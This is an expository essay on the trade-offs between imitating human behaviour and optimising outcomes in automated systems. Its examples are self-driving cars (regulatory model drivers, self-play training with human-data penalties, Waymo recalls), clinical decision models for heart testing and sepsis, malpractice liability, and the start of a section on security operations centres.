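Designers and regulators can avoid the faults of average drivers by using a hypothetical good driver as the standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase comes from criminal law, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, so a habit can fall below the standard even if most drivers share it.

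UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, includes a similar model driver. When another car cuts in, this driver needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds more to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before braking starts. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about three quarters of the acceleration of gravity. Regulators can simulate this driver to decide which collisions an automated car should be able to prevent.

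Waymo built a model called NIEON, which represents a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. In 2022, Waymo's own researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with either this model or Waymo's software. In 16 simulations where the replaced driver had to respond to someone else's action, the model prevented 10 crashes (62.5%) and the software prevented 12 (75%).

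A driver who is always attentive can still have bad habits. NIEON describes how quickly someone responds once a conflict has begun, not whether that person stopped at the previous sign or kept to the speed limit. The British standard can cover such habits because it also requires care, but someone has to decide what care means in each case. The European dispute over Tesla's speed setting is partly about whether a careful driver may travel at 55 km/h where the limit is 50.

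Engineers can't record an ideal driver, but they can approximate one by choosing careful demonstrators or editing recordings of ordinary drivers. Ren and colleagues, for example, moved late corrections to an earlier moment in the recordings. A car trained this way might brake as an alert person would every time. No human driver stays alert for a million miles, but each instance of braking would look familiar to the people around the car.

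## Driving: when unusual behaviour is the danger

Drivers rely on one another to behave in familiar ways. A driver following another car leaves only enough room for what cars usually do. An unusual action can therefore cause a crash even if it would have been safe on an empty road.

A self-driving car that brakes where no human driver would is more likely to be hit from behind, because the driver following it may take longer to react. Suppose two cars approach a junction at 50 km/h and the one in front brakes. If both brake equally hard, the driver behind avoids a crash as long as the gap between the cars is longer than the distance they travel before braking. When a red light gives an obvious reason to stop, that driver may react within one second and need a gap of 14 metres. When the light is green and the driver has glanced at a side road, they may take two seconds to react and need 28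 metres.

This applies to good actions as well as bad ones. A car that stops fully at a stop sign where seven in ten drivers roll through may surprise the driver behind. The risk is probably small, because about a quarter of drivers do stop and people are used to it, but people are less prepared for rarer actions. The guarantees for quantilizers guard against rare actions because nobody knows how much harm they might do, whereas on the road an action can be more harmful because it is rare.

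Some driving habits are pure convention. Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) points out that training cars only among copies of themselves does not favour either side. Such cars may also drive closer together than human reaction times allow.

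*Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (Jin, 2025) notes that engineers base the design of traffic-light junctions on human reaction times and braking. Suppose a yellow light lasts 3.5 seconds. A driver at 50 km/h who reacts in one second and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 46 metres to stop, and would cover 49 metres during the yellow by driving on, so this driver can always either stop or reach the junction in time. A car at the same speed and with the same reaction time that never braked harder than 1.5 m/s² would need 78 metres to stop. If it was between 49 and 78 metres from the junction when the light turned yellow, it could do neither, so braking that might look cautious would make it run a red light.

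### Half an hour of human driving

Researchers can measure how much familiar behaviour matters by training simulated cars with and without human examples. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, cars learned by *self-play*, which means that each car practised among others running the same policy. A car gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. It was not scored on keeping to a normal speed, giving way or leaving space for others.

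The researchers trained other cars in the same way but added a KL penalty for departing from a model that imitated human drivers. They built versions of this model from different amounts of data, ranging from 10 minutes to 30 hours of recordings. The recordings came from Waymo vehicles driven by experts, so the cars stayed close to professional driving rather than average driving.

For the main test, the researchers put one trained car into each of 10,000 new scenes and replayed the recorded movements of everyone else. They counted a collision as the car's fault if it drove into a vehicle ahead of it. For comparison, they tested SMART, an imitation system. Its strongest version learned from the full Waymo dataset, about 52 days of driving, and then trained further in simulation.

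| Training method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
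| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Using half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of the imitation system, which had learned from 2,500 times as much data.

The cars trained by self-play alone drove very fast, squeezed through narrow gaps and swerved around other vehicles. They finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the penalised cars. The training method gives early rewards more weight than late ones, so the cars learn to arrive as soon as possible, while most people only want to arrive on time. The penalised cars kept longer gaps, gave way at junctions and avoided cutting in.

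Their collisions were also less severe. Among the cars trained by self-play alone, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises sharply. With the penalty, the share was 2.0%. (The average severity that the researchers report for the first group is too low to be consistent with the 23.3%, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.)

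The penalty also made some outcomes worse. Cars trained with 30 minutes of human data left the road more than twice as often as those trained by self-play alone. Other vehicles also hit them more often, at a rate of 1.3% compared with 0.6% for self-play alone (all collisions minus at-fault collisions). With 10 minutes of data, this rate was 2.5%, which made total collisions more frequent than with no human data. Assuming no car both collided and left the road in the same scene, 3.3% of cars trained by self-play alone did one or the other, compared with 3.4% of those trained with 30 minutes of human data. This total fell clearly only with three hours or more of data.

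Some of the extra collisions may come from the test itself. A replayed vehicle can't brake, so it will hit the back of any car that is slower than the driver in the original recording. A real driver would usually slow down, but might also be startled by an odd manoeuvre, and the replay includes neither reaction. The test therefore measures how well a car fits in with traffic that behaves normally, but not how people would respond to the car.

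The researchers partly addressed this by running the 200 most interactive scenes with simulated drivers that adjust their speed to keep a safe gap. In this traffic, 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%. The benefit was smaller than with replayed traffic, where the rate in the same scenes fell from 4.9% to 2.6%. The full-data imitation system's rate with replayed traffic was 2.7%, so the penalised car's advantage over it almost disappeared in these difficult scenes.

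The earlier, smaller experiment by Cornelisse and Vinitsky followed a similar pattern. In new scenes with replayed traffic, 27.3% of the cars trained by self-play alone collided, compared with 14.65% of those with a penalty based on 30 minutes of human driving. The penalised cars reached their destinations more often (76% against 67%) but again left the road more often (9.3% against 7.0%). Cars trained only to imitate human driving collided about as often as the penalised cars (14.4%) but reached their destinations only 44% of the time.

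### Why a poor imitation was enough

The imitation behind the 30-minute penalty drove badly. When it controlled one car among replayed traffic in the 2026 experiment, the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road only 37% of the time. The cars trained with it as an anchor succeeded 97% of the time in the same kind of test. They learned to avoid crashes from the score and the equivalent of about 60 years of simulated practice. The human data mainly led them to adopt one familiar way of driving among the many that would have earned a high score.

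The full-data imitation system drove most like people but caused more than twice as many collisions as the penalised cars. On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic, it scored 0.755, compared with 0.725 for the penalised cars and 0.680 for the cars trained by self-play alone.

The form of the penalty helps explain how a car could stay close to a poor driver and still drive well. The usual KL penalty averages over the actions that the system takes. The researchers used the reverse version, which averages over the actions that the imitation would take. This penalises a car more for neglecting what people do than for adding something new. Suppose a car copies the imitation half of the time and otherwise does something the imitation never does. The reverse divergence is ln(2), or about 0.69, however strange the new action is, while the usual divergence is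 infinite.

This leaves more room for corrections but gives much less protection against a rare disaster. A car that followed the imitation 99.9% of the time and did something catastrophic the rest of the time would have a divergence of only 0.001. In this experiment, that protection had to come from the point lost for each collision. This works for collisions because a simulator can detect them easily, but it would not work for a harm the designers had forgotten to include in the score.

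### Waymo's more assertive cars

In 2025 Waymo made its cars drive more assertively, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. A car that waits for a much larger gap than a person would accept may seem safe, but drivers behind it have to stop unexpectedly and may try to get round it.

Driving more like people also risks adopting their violations, and a car trying to stay out of others' way can make mistakes even without copying anyone. Waymo's school-bus violations in autumn 2025 are an example of the second. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced them to an August software release that changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. Waymo knew of no collisions from this fault and did not attribute it to the broader change in driving style.

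The effect of assertive driving on crashes is still unclear. The data in the IIHS study end in 2024, before the change. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) mentions a newer figure from Waymo of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But an overall comparison with human drivers can't isolate the effect of one change. That would require crash rates from before and after the change, on similar roads and adjusted for other software updates.

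### Mistakes that most drivers would avoid

In several of Waymo's 2026 recalls, ordinary human behaviour would have been safer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in April and May in which Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Twelve of the 13 cases happened on two days, as one would expect when every car runs the same policy and meets the same road layout.

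Waymo gave two possible causes. The software either put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Restricting the cars to human-typical actions would help only with the first, because the restriction depends on the software recognising the situation that people would be responding to. If the software detects a closed lane, a base policy learned from people will make driving into it very unlikely. If it doesn't, the same policy will have the car drive at full speed, as people do in an open lane.

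Waymo's update dealt with both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which provides some protection when detection is uncertain. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. But according to Rivers, its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

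The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock and briefly drove on the shoulder before police blocked its way. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a rolling roadblock, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, often so that crews can clear the road ahead. When Hogan first met one, he did not know what was happening, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway. Most people would probably do the same, because they can guess what the police want even if they have never seen the manoeuvre. An imitation system may have few recordings of rolling roadblocks to learn from, so it might not reproduce this response even if every driver in its data would have known what to do.

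California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, which it called "an imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo then stopped its freeway service nationwide. It filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, and kept them off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents behind this recall. People also drive into closed lanes, and the number of incidents alone doesn't show whether Waymo's cars do so more often per mile. But a car in a closed lane is especially dangerous because workers there don't expect traffic and may be standing in the lane or facing away from the car.

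Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view. A human driver would normally remember that an officer was controlling the junction and wait to see the next signal. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before filing the recall.

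The school-bus problem has also returned. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs*, describes the inquiry as a test of whether the 2025 recall worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

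Illegally passing a school bus is a less clear example of a mistake that people avoid, because human drivers do it too. Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do it before deciding on the 2025 recall. But Waymo's cars stopped for buses and then set off again while the lights were still flashing, which a human driver probably wouldn't do. A child who sees a car stop may think it is safe to cross.

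### Do safety and human-likeness compete?

Jin argues that safety and human-likeness are complementary, and supports this with a mathematical model of one car following another. In the model, the following driver constantly works out what would happen if the car ahead braked to a stop. To be safe, the spacing between the cars must be at least:

ζ′ + vτ′ + v²/(2β) − v_L²/(2β_L)

Here *v* is the follower's speed, *v_L* is the leader's speed, τ′ is the follower's reaction time and ζ′ is the smallest acceptable spacing when both cars are stationary. The follower brakes no harder than β and assumes the leader will brake no harder than β_L. The formula adds up the distance the follower needs to stop and subtracts the distance the leader covers while stopping.

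Jin proved that a car that starts with enough spacing and follows the model's rules never collides, rolls backwards or brakes harder than β. In a simulation, a car approaching a stationary vehicle at about 108 km/h stopped in roughly 302 metres, as the formula predicts.

The proof holds only if the leader brakes no harder than the follower assumes. Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, the follower reacts in one second and can brake at 5 m/s², and the cars must stay at least 5 metres apart. If the follower assumes the leader will brake at no more than 5 m/s², a gap of about 19 metres is enough. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower needs about 26 metres. Even a driver who follows provably safe rules therefore depends on the car ahead to brake in a familiar way, which supports Jin's view that human-like behaviour is a safety feature.

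The model is less convincing as evidence that the two goals never conflict. It covers only a single lane and leaves out emergencies, and Jin has not yet fitted it to recordings of real drivers. The simulated car also switches instantly from accelerating to braking at about 1.6 m/s², which no person does. Jin acknowledges this limitation.

A bigger problem is that Jin's model of a human-like driver keeps to the speed limit and always leaves enough room to stop, which many real drivers don't do. Jin has therefore shown that safety is compatible with the habits of a good driver, much like the ideal drivers that regulators use as a standard. But human driving also includes rolling stops, speeding and late braking, and imitating these habits would make a car less safe.

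A designer can often resolve the conflict by asking how a deviation affects the people nearby. Braking for a pedestrian half a second earlier than most drivers would is unusual, but it lets the car slow more gently and gives the driver behind more warning. Stopping suddenly in a clear lane is also unusual, and it gives that driver less time to react. A car can therefore be more careful than human drivers without being hard to predict, as long as it keeps to the conventions others rely on, such as which side to drive on, who goes first and what a police officer's raised hand means.

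## Clinical decisions: copying doctors or learning from outcomes

Engineers can test a car in a simulator and count its crashes, but they have no comparable simulator for patients. A medical system therefore has to learn from records of what doctors did and what happened next. A designer can train it to predict either the doctor's decision, which is imitation learning, or the patient's outcome. These approaches lead to different advice wherever doctors share a mistake.

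### Testing for heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, looked for shared mistakes in how emergency doctors check for a blocked heart artery. They used records of 246,265 emergency visits between 2010 and 2015 at a large, highly ranked American hospital. A doctor who suspects a blockage can order a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder, or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist inserts an instrument into the arteries. Both are expensive, and catheterisation can cause kidney failure or a stroke. Doctors ordered at least one of these tests in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients were then treated for a blockage.

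The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using up to 16,405 facts known about each patient on arrival. They used the model only to sort other patients into groups by risk, then checked what had happened to each group instead of assuming that the model was right when it disagreed with a doctor.

Over-testing was fairly easy to establish because tested patients have results. Among the 20% of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost about $1.35 million for each year of life gained. A common limit for good value is $150,000, and 62% of the tests exceeded it. The average cost was $89,714, which is below that limit, so the average alone would suggest that the hospital was testing sensibly.

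Under-testing was harder to show. Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group, but the rest had no test results, and their doctors may have had good reasons not to test them. A doctor can see how ill a patient looks and can read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that the model did not receive. If the model's predictions were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would find ten times as many blockages as the actual tests had found, which is implausible. The doctors clearly had useful information that the model lacked, because when the researchers added ECGs for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones.

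Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore counted how many untested patients died, developed a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of heart damage within 30 days, rather than trying to guess the missing test results. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients, but 15.6% in the highest-risk group and 6.8% in the next-highest.

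These figures show that the patients were at high risk, but not that doctors were wrong to leave them untested. Some may have been too frail for treatment. But a doctor who suspected a heart problem in a frail patient would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Among the highest-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% had one of these events, so their doctors seem to have missed the risk.

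The researchers also compared hospital shifts with different testing rates, since patients don't choose their shift. More testing had no clear effect on patients' health on average. But the highest-risk patients were about a third less likely to die within a year if they arrived during the shifts with the most testing, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. This comparison depends on different shifts receiving similar patients, and the measured differences between their patients were very small. The researchers also found over-testing and under-testing across 4.4 million Medicare visits nationwide, although the insurance records weren't detailed enough to repeat every check.

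### What an imitator would learn from these doctors

Doctors had much of this error in common. The model that best predicted their decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted blockages used 224. Doctors weighed most of the 49 sensibly but neglected the others. They also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms. They were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients with chest pain than other patients with the same predicted risk.

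A system trained to predict these doctors' decisions would learn the same simplified picture of risk. If it knew only a patient's risk group and always took the most common action, it would never test anyone, because even in the highest-risk group, doctors left more than 60% of patients untested.

Recording only the doctors who test least, to avoid wasted tests, would make the under-testing worse. Between the shifts with the most testing and those with the least, the testing rate fell from 3.0% to 0.4% for the lowest-risk patients and from 32.3% to 5.8% for the highest-risk patients. Recording experienced doctors would be better, because they tested less overall but tested slightly more of the highest-risk patients with each extra year of experience.

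Learning from outcomes could improve decisions for both groups. In a conservative simulation of better decisions, Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that the hospital could do 47% fewer tests, with 29% of the remaining tests going to patients whom doctors were not testing. Testing a patient in the highest-risk group is human-typical, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.38 could test all of them if its score reflected their health. The restriction to human-typical actions would therefore allow these improvements, and the harm would come from using the doctor's decision as the target.

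### Knee pain that the gradings missed

The choice of target also matters when a system reads medical images. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Many researchers attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

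In 2021, a team that included both of the heart attack researchers tested this explanation. They trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict each patient's reported pain rather than the radiologist's grade, then tested it on X-rays from 1,295 other patients. Radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays evidently contained signs of painful damage that the grading scale left out. A network trained to reproduce the grades would have left them out too, and it would have appeared more accurate the more closely it matched the grades.

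A network that learns from patients still needs representative data. When the researchers trained the network without Black patients, its advantage over the grades in explaining the difference fell by about half. The network also explained only 16% of the overall variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it relied on.

If doctors used the network's score instead of the grade to decide which severely painful knees to consider for surgery, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. But the researchers could not test whether the additional patients would benefit from an operation.

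### Why medical records favour usual treatments

Everyone in the knee study reported their pain, and the researchers could follow untested heart patients for 30 days. Learning from outcomes is harder for treatment choices, because a patient's record shows only the result of the treatment they received. If doctors almost never give a drug to a certain kind of patient, any estimate of its effect on those patients is largely a guess. Statisticians call this the *overlap problem*, because the treatments a new policy would choose overlap too little with the ones doctors chose.

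A standard way to evaluate a new policy from old records is *weighted importance sampling*. Like the method of Prinster and colleagues, it weights each recorded action by how much more often the new policy π would take it than doctors did. Multiplying these ratios over a patient's whole stay gives the patient's weight *w*. If *R* is a number for how well the patient did, the estimated value of the new policy is a weighted average over all patients:

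V(π) = Σ wR / Σ w

Patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have acted count heavily, and the rest count for little or nothing, so the usable evidence shrinks with each additional decision. Suppose doctors agree with the new policy on 70% of decisions and each patient's stay involves 12 decisions. Then only 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, of stays match throughout, which leaves about 53 useful patients in a database of 3,855.

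In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) report that when they evaluated a policy for treating sepsis on 3,855 patients, the effective sample was a few dozen. Policies closer to current practice have more matching records, and they conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining what doctors already do, not for discovering new treatments. The reason to stay near human behaviour here is not fear of catastrophe but lack of evidence, since a rare treatment may be excellent and still have too few records to show it.

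Records also leave out things that doctors notice, and this can make a good treatment look harmful. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the database, but their doctor sees that 20 are grey and confused and gives a drug only to them. Without the drug, 10 of those 20 would have died, but with it 8 die. Of the 80 untreated patients, 8 die. In the database, the death rate is 40% with the drug and 10% without it, so the drug appears to quadruple the risk of death when it saved two lives. A system that learned only from these records would stop giving the drug.

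Missing information can also make doctors look worse than they are. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) points out that the usual evaluation treats doctors as if they chose treatments at random for patients who look the same in the data. A doctor who knows which of those patients need a treatment can get better outcomes than a system that scores higher in the evaluation.

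### The AI Clinician

Sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure, has become the main test case for these methods. Its main treatments include intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give, and there is good evidence that some of their choices are poor.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned to choose doses from records of 17,083 intensive care admissions. The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states. At each step, the system could choose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The researchers counted how often each combination led from one state to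 another. They then used *reinforcement learning*, which searches for the policy with the highest expected score over a series of decisions. They scored survival as 100 points and death as −100.

They also kept the system near human practice by excluding any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the records, so the AI Clinician could choose only treatments that doctors gave reasonably often. But this restriction did not stop it from choosing those treatments much more often than doctors did.

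On 79,073 admissions from a separate database, the system's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Patients whose doses matched its advice had the lowest death rate. This is encouraging but doesn't by itself show that the advice was better, because patients who need unusual doses may also be harder to save.

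Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the 500 versions of the original model, a policy of never giving any drugs scored higher than the doctors did. They argued that the evaluation gave too little weight to very sick patients. If a patient died despite good treatment, the death counted against the doctors but hardly affected the score of a policy that would have done something different, because the patient's weight in that policy's score was close to zero.

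Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour steps. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. If the summary for that period shows normal pressure together with the drug, the system may learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. When Jeter and colleagues built their own version with one-hour steps, it recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for many hours.

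Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug policy scored well because only the healthiest patients had received no drugs, so its evaluation counted only them. They said this could not explain their own result, because the AI Clinician gave more vasopressors than doctors did. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, a much smaller group of patients and one hand-picked example. They accepted that four-hour intervals were coarse and said the system was far from ready to direct treatment.

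The reply answers the claim that the AI Clinician had only learned to avoid treatment. But it also confirms that this evaluation method can rank a plainly dangerous policy above real doctors. Scoring higher than the doctors by this method is therefore weak evidence that a policy would save lives.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the dose the AI Clinician recommended. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer matched, but the AI Clinician would still recommend those doses every time. Its restriction ruled out treatments that doctors almost never gave, but still allowed large departures from common practice on limited evidence.

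Later models have the same evaluation problem. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that newer sepsis systems rely on the same kind of estimate, so reliable comparisons of their performance "remain elusive". *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* tested another popular algorithm and found that its sepsis policy could change significantly with the length of the time step, the choice of score or even the random numbers used to start training.

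### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock (severe sepsis with very low blood pressure) with the vasopressor norepinephrine. If that isn't enough, guidelines suggest considering a second drug, vasopressin, but give little advice on when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement learning model to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. This decision is easier to study than one with 25 possible actions because there are only two, so the records contain more examples of each.

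They developed the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The score combined survival in hospital with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during shock.

| In the 10,217 patients from other hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
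|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule recommended vasopressin for 2.8 times as many patients as doctors gave it to, usually at an earlier stage of the illness. Starting vasopressin is an ordinary action, and doctors in one of the databases did so for 47% of patients. But even when doctors started the drug and the rule also recommended it, the starting hour was the same only 14% of the time.

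After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, Kalimouttou and colleagues found that the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' actions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, that reduction would lower the share to about 35%. Matching the rule was also associated with much lower odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support. Three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin whenever lactate rises above 4, did worse than the doctors.

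This isn't proof, mainly because nobody assigned patients to the rule. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were fairly modestly linked (a ratio of about 1.46) to both survival and whether doctors followed the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest one possibility, which is that doctors who start vasopressin early may also watch their patients more closely.

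They looked for signs of such bias. For example, they tested whether following the rule appeared to affect whether a patient died in an odd or even time block, which it could not do, and found no apparent effect. But the main result was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps, gave every part of the score equal weight or gave later outcomes less weight.

Earlier randomised trials also give reason for caution. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study for intensive care doctors, notes that vasopressin did not significantly reduce deaths in those trials. The trials tested the drug rather than this way of timing it, so they don't refute the rule. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these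 decisions better than clinicians do. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, which discusses a different 2025 study of patient records, concludes that the severity of shock matters more than any fixed time limit. The learned rule partly reflects this, since it uses norepinephrine dose, lactate and organ function as well as time.

Kalimouttou and colleagues say the rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings. A trial could settle the question where more records can't, because random assignment prevents whatever the doctor noticed from influencing which treatment the patient gets.

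### Advice in difficult cases

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors use such advice on written cases rather than patients. They first evaluated another sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions overall, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as those where the reasonable treatments varied widely. Doctors are most likely to want help with these cases, and the model has fewer similar patients to learn from.

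The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and as a group they chose nearly eight different treatments per case on average. A system that sampled from their decisions would do no better, and it would have no single standard practice to copy.

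The model's top recommendation was optimal even less often, at 31.8% of the time, but physicians who saw it chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment. The improvement over physicians without advice was not statistically significant, but the result shows that people can sometimes benefit from a flawed recommendation without following it.

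The experts' ratings also limit what this experiment can show, because the experts will rate an unusual treatment as poor if they do not yet know that it would save more lives.

### How liability protects common practice

Even a doctor who trusts unusual advice may hesitate to follow it for fear of a lawsuit. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice generally must show that the doctor's care fell below the professional standard and that this caused an injury. Courts have traditionally defined that standard largely by what other competent doctors do, so following common practice offers some protection.

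This can favour the worse treatment. Suppose the usual treatment leads to 40 deaths per 100 patients and an unusual one to 35. A doctor who gives the usual treatment can defend each death by showing that colleagues would have done the same. If the doctor gives the unusual treatment, there are fewer deaths to defend, but in each case the family's lawyer can point to the departure from normal care. Nobody can identify the five patients who survived because of the unusual treatment, so they can't testify for the doctor.

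In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen concluded that the legally safest way for doctors to use AI was to confirm decisions that already met the standard of care. AI used this way adds little where the standard itself is mistaken.

Liability does punish some errors. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a set of slides by Obermeyer, lists missed heart attacks as still the top malpractice claim. This gives doctors a reason to test patients with chest pain, whom they already test too much. It gives them less reason to test a high-risk patient without typical symptoms, because a doctor who misses a blockage in such a patient can say most others would have missed it too.

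Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the pressure to follow common practice may be weaker than the legal argument implies. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor received advice from an AI system. When the system had advised standard care, jurors judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had advised unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care had no similar advantage. The jurors seem to have given some credit for following the AI as well as for following custom. However, they answered a survey after reading a short description, without hearing expert witnesses or a judge's instructions.

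In a 2025 experiment led by Michael Bernstein, mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient whose radiologist had missed an abnormality on a scan if an AI system had flagged it than if the system had missed it too. This creates a different pressure on doctors, who may face legal risk for ignoring advice as well as for following it. The easiest response is to accept whatever the system recommends. If the system copies other doctors, accepting its recommendations would further strengthen those doctors' habits.

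The legal standard is also changing. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence American courts, approved a new statement on medical malpractice that gives less weight to custom and more to evidence about what competent care requires. Courts don't have to adopt it, but where they do, a doctor with strong trial evidence for an unusual treatment should find that treatment easier to defend. A rule supported only by old records, like the one for vasopressin, would still be hard to rely on.

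## Security operations: copying analysts and matching their pace

Mullainathan and Obermeyer could check doctors' decisions against what happened to patients over the next 30 days. Security analysts often can't make this kind of check, because an attack that nobody notices leaves no outcome in the records. A system trained on those records may have only the analysts' verdicts to learn from. It also faces attackers who can act faster than analysts.

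A *security operations centre* (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Software raises an *alert* when it detects something suspicious, such as logins to one account from Seattle and Moscow within two hours. Junior analysts close the alert if it seems harmless and otherwise escalate it to more experienced colleagues. If the attack is real, someone *contains* it, for example by locking the account or disconnecting a computer from the network.

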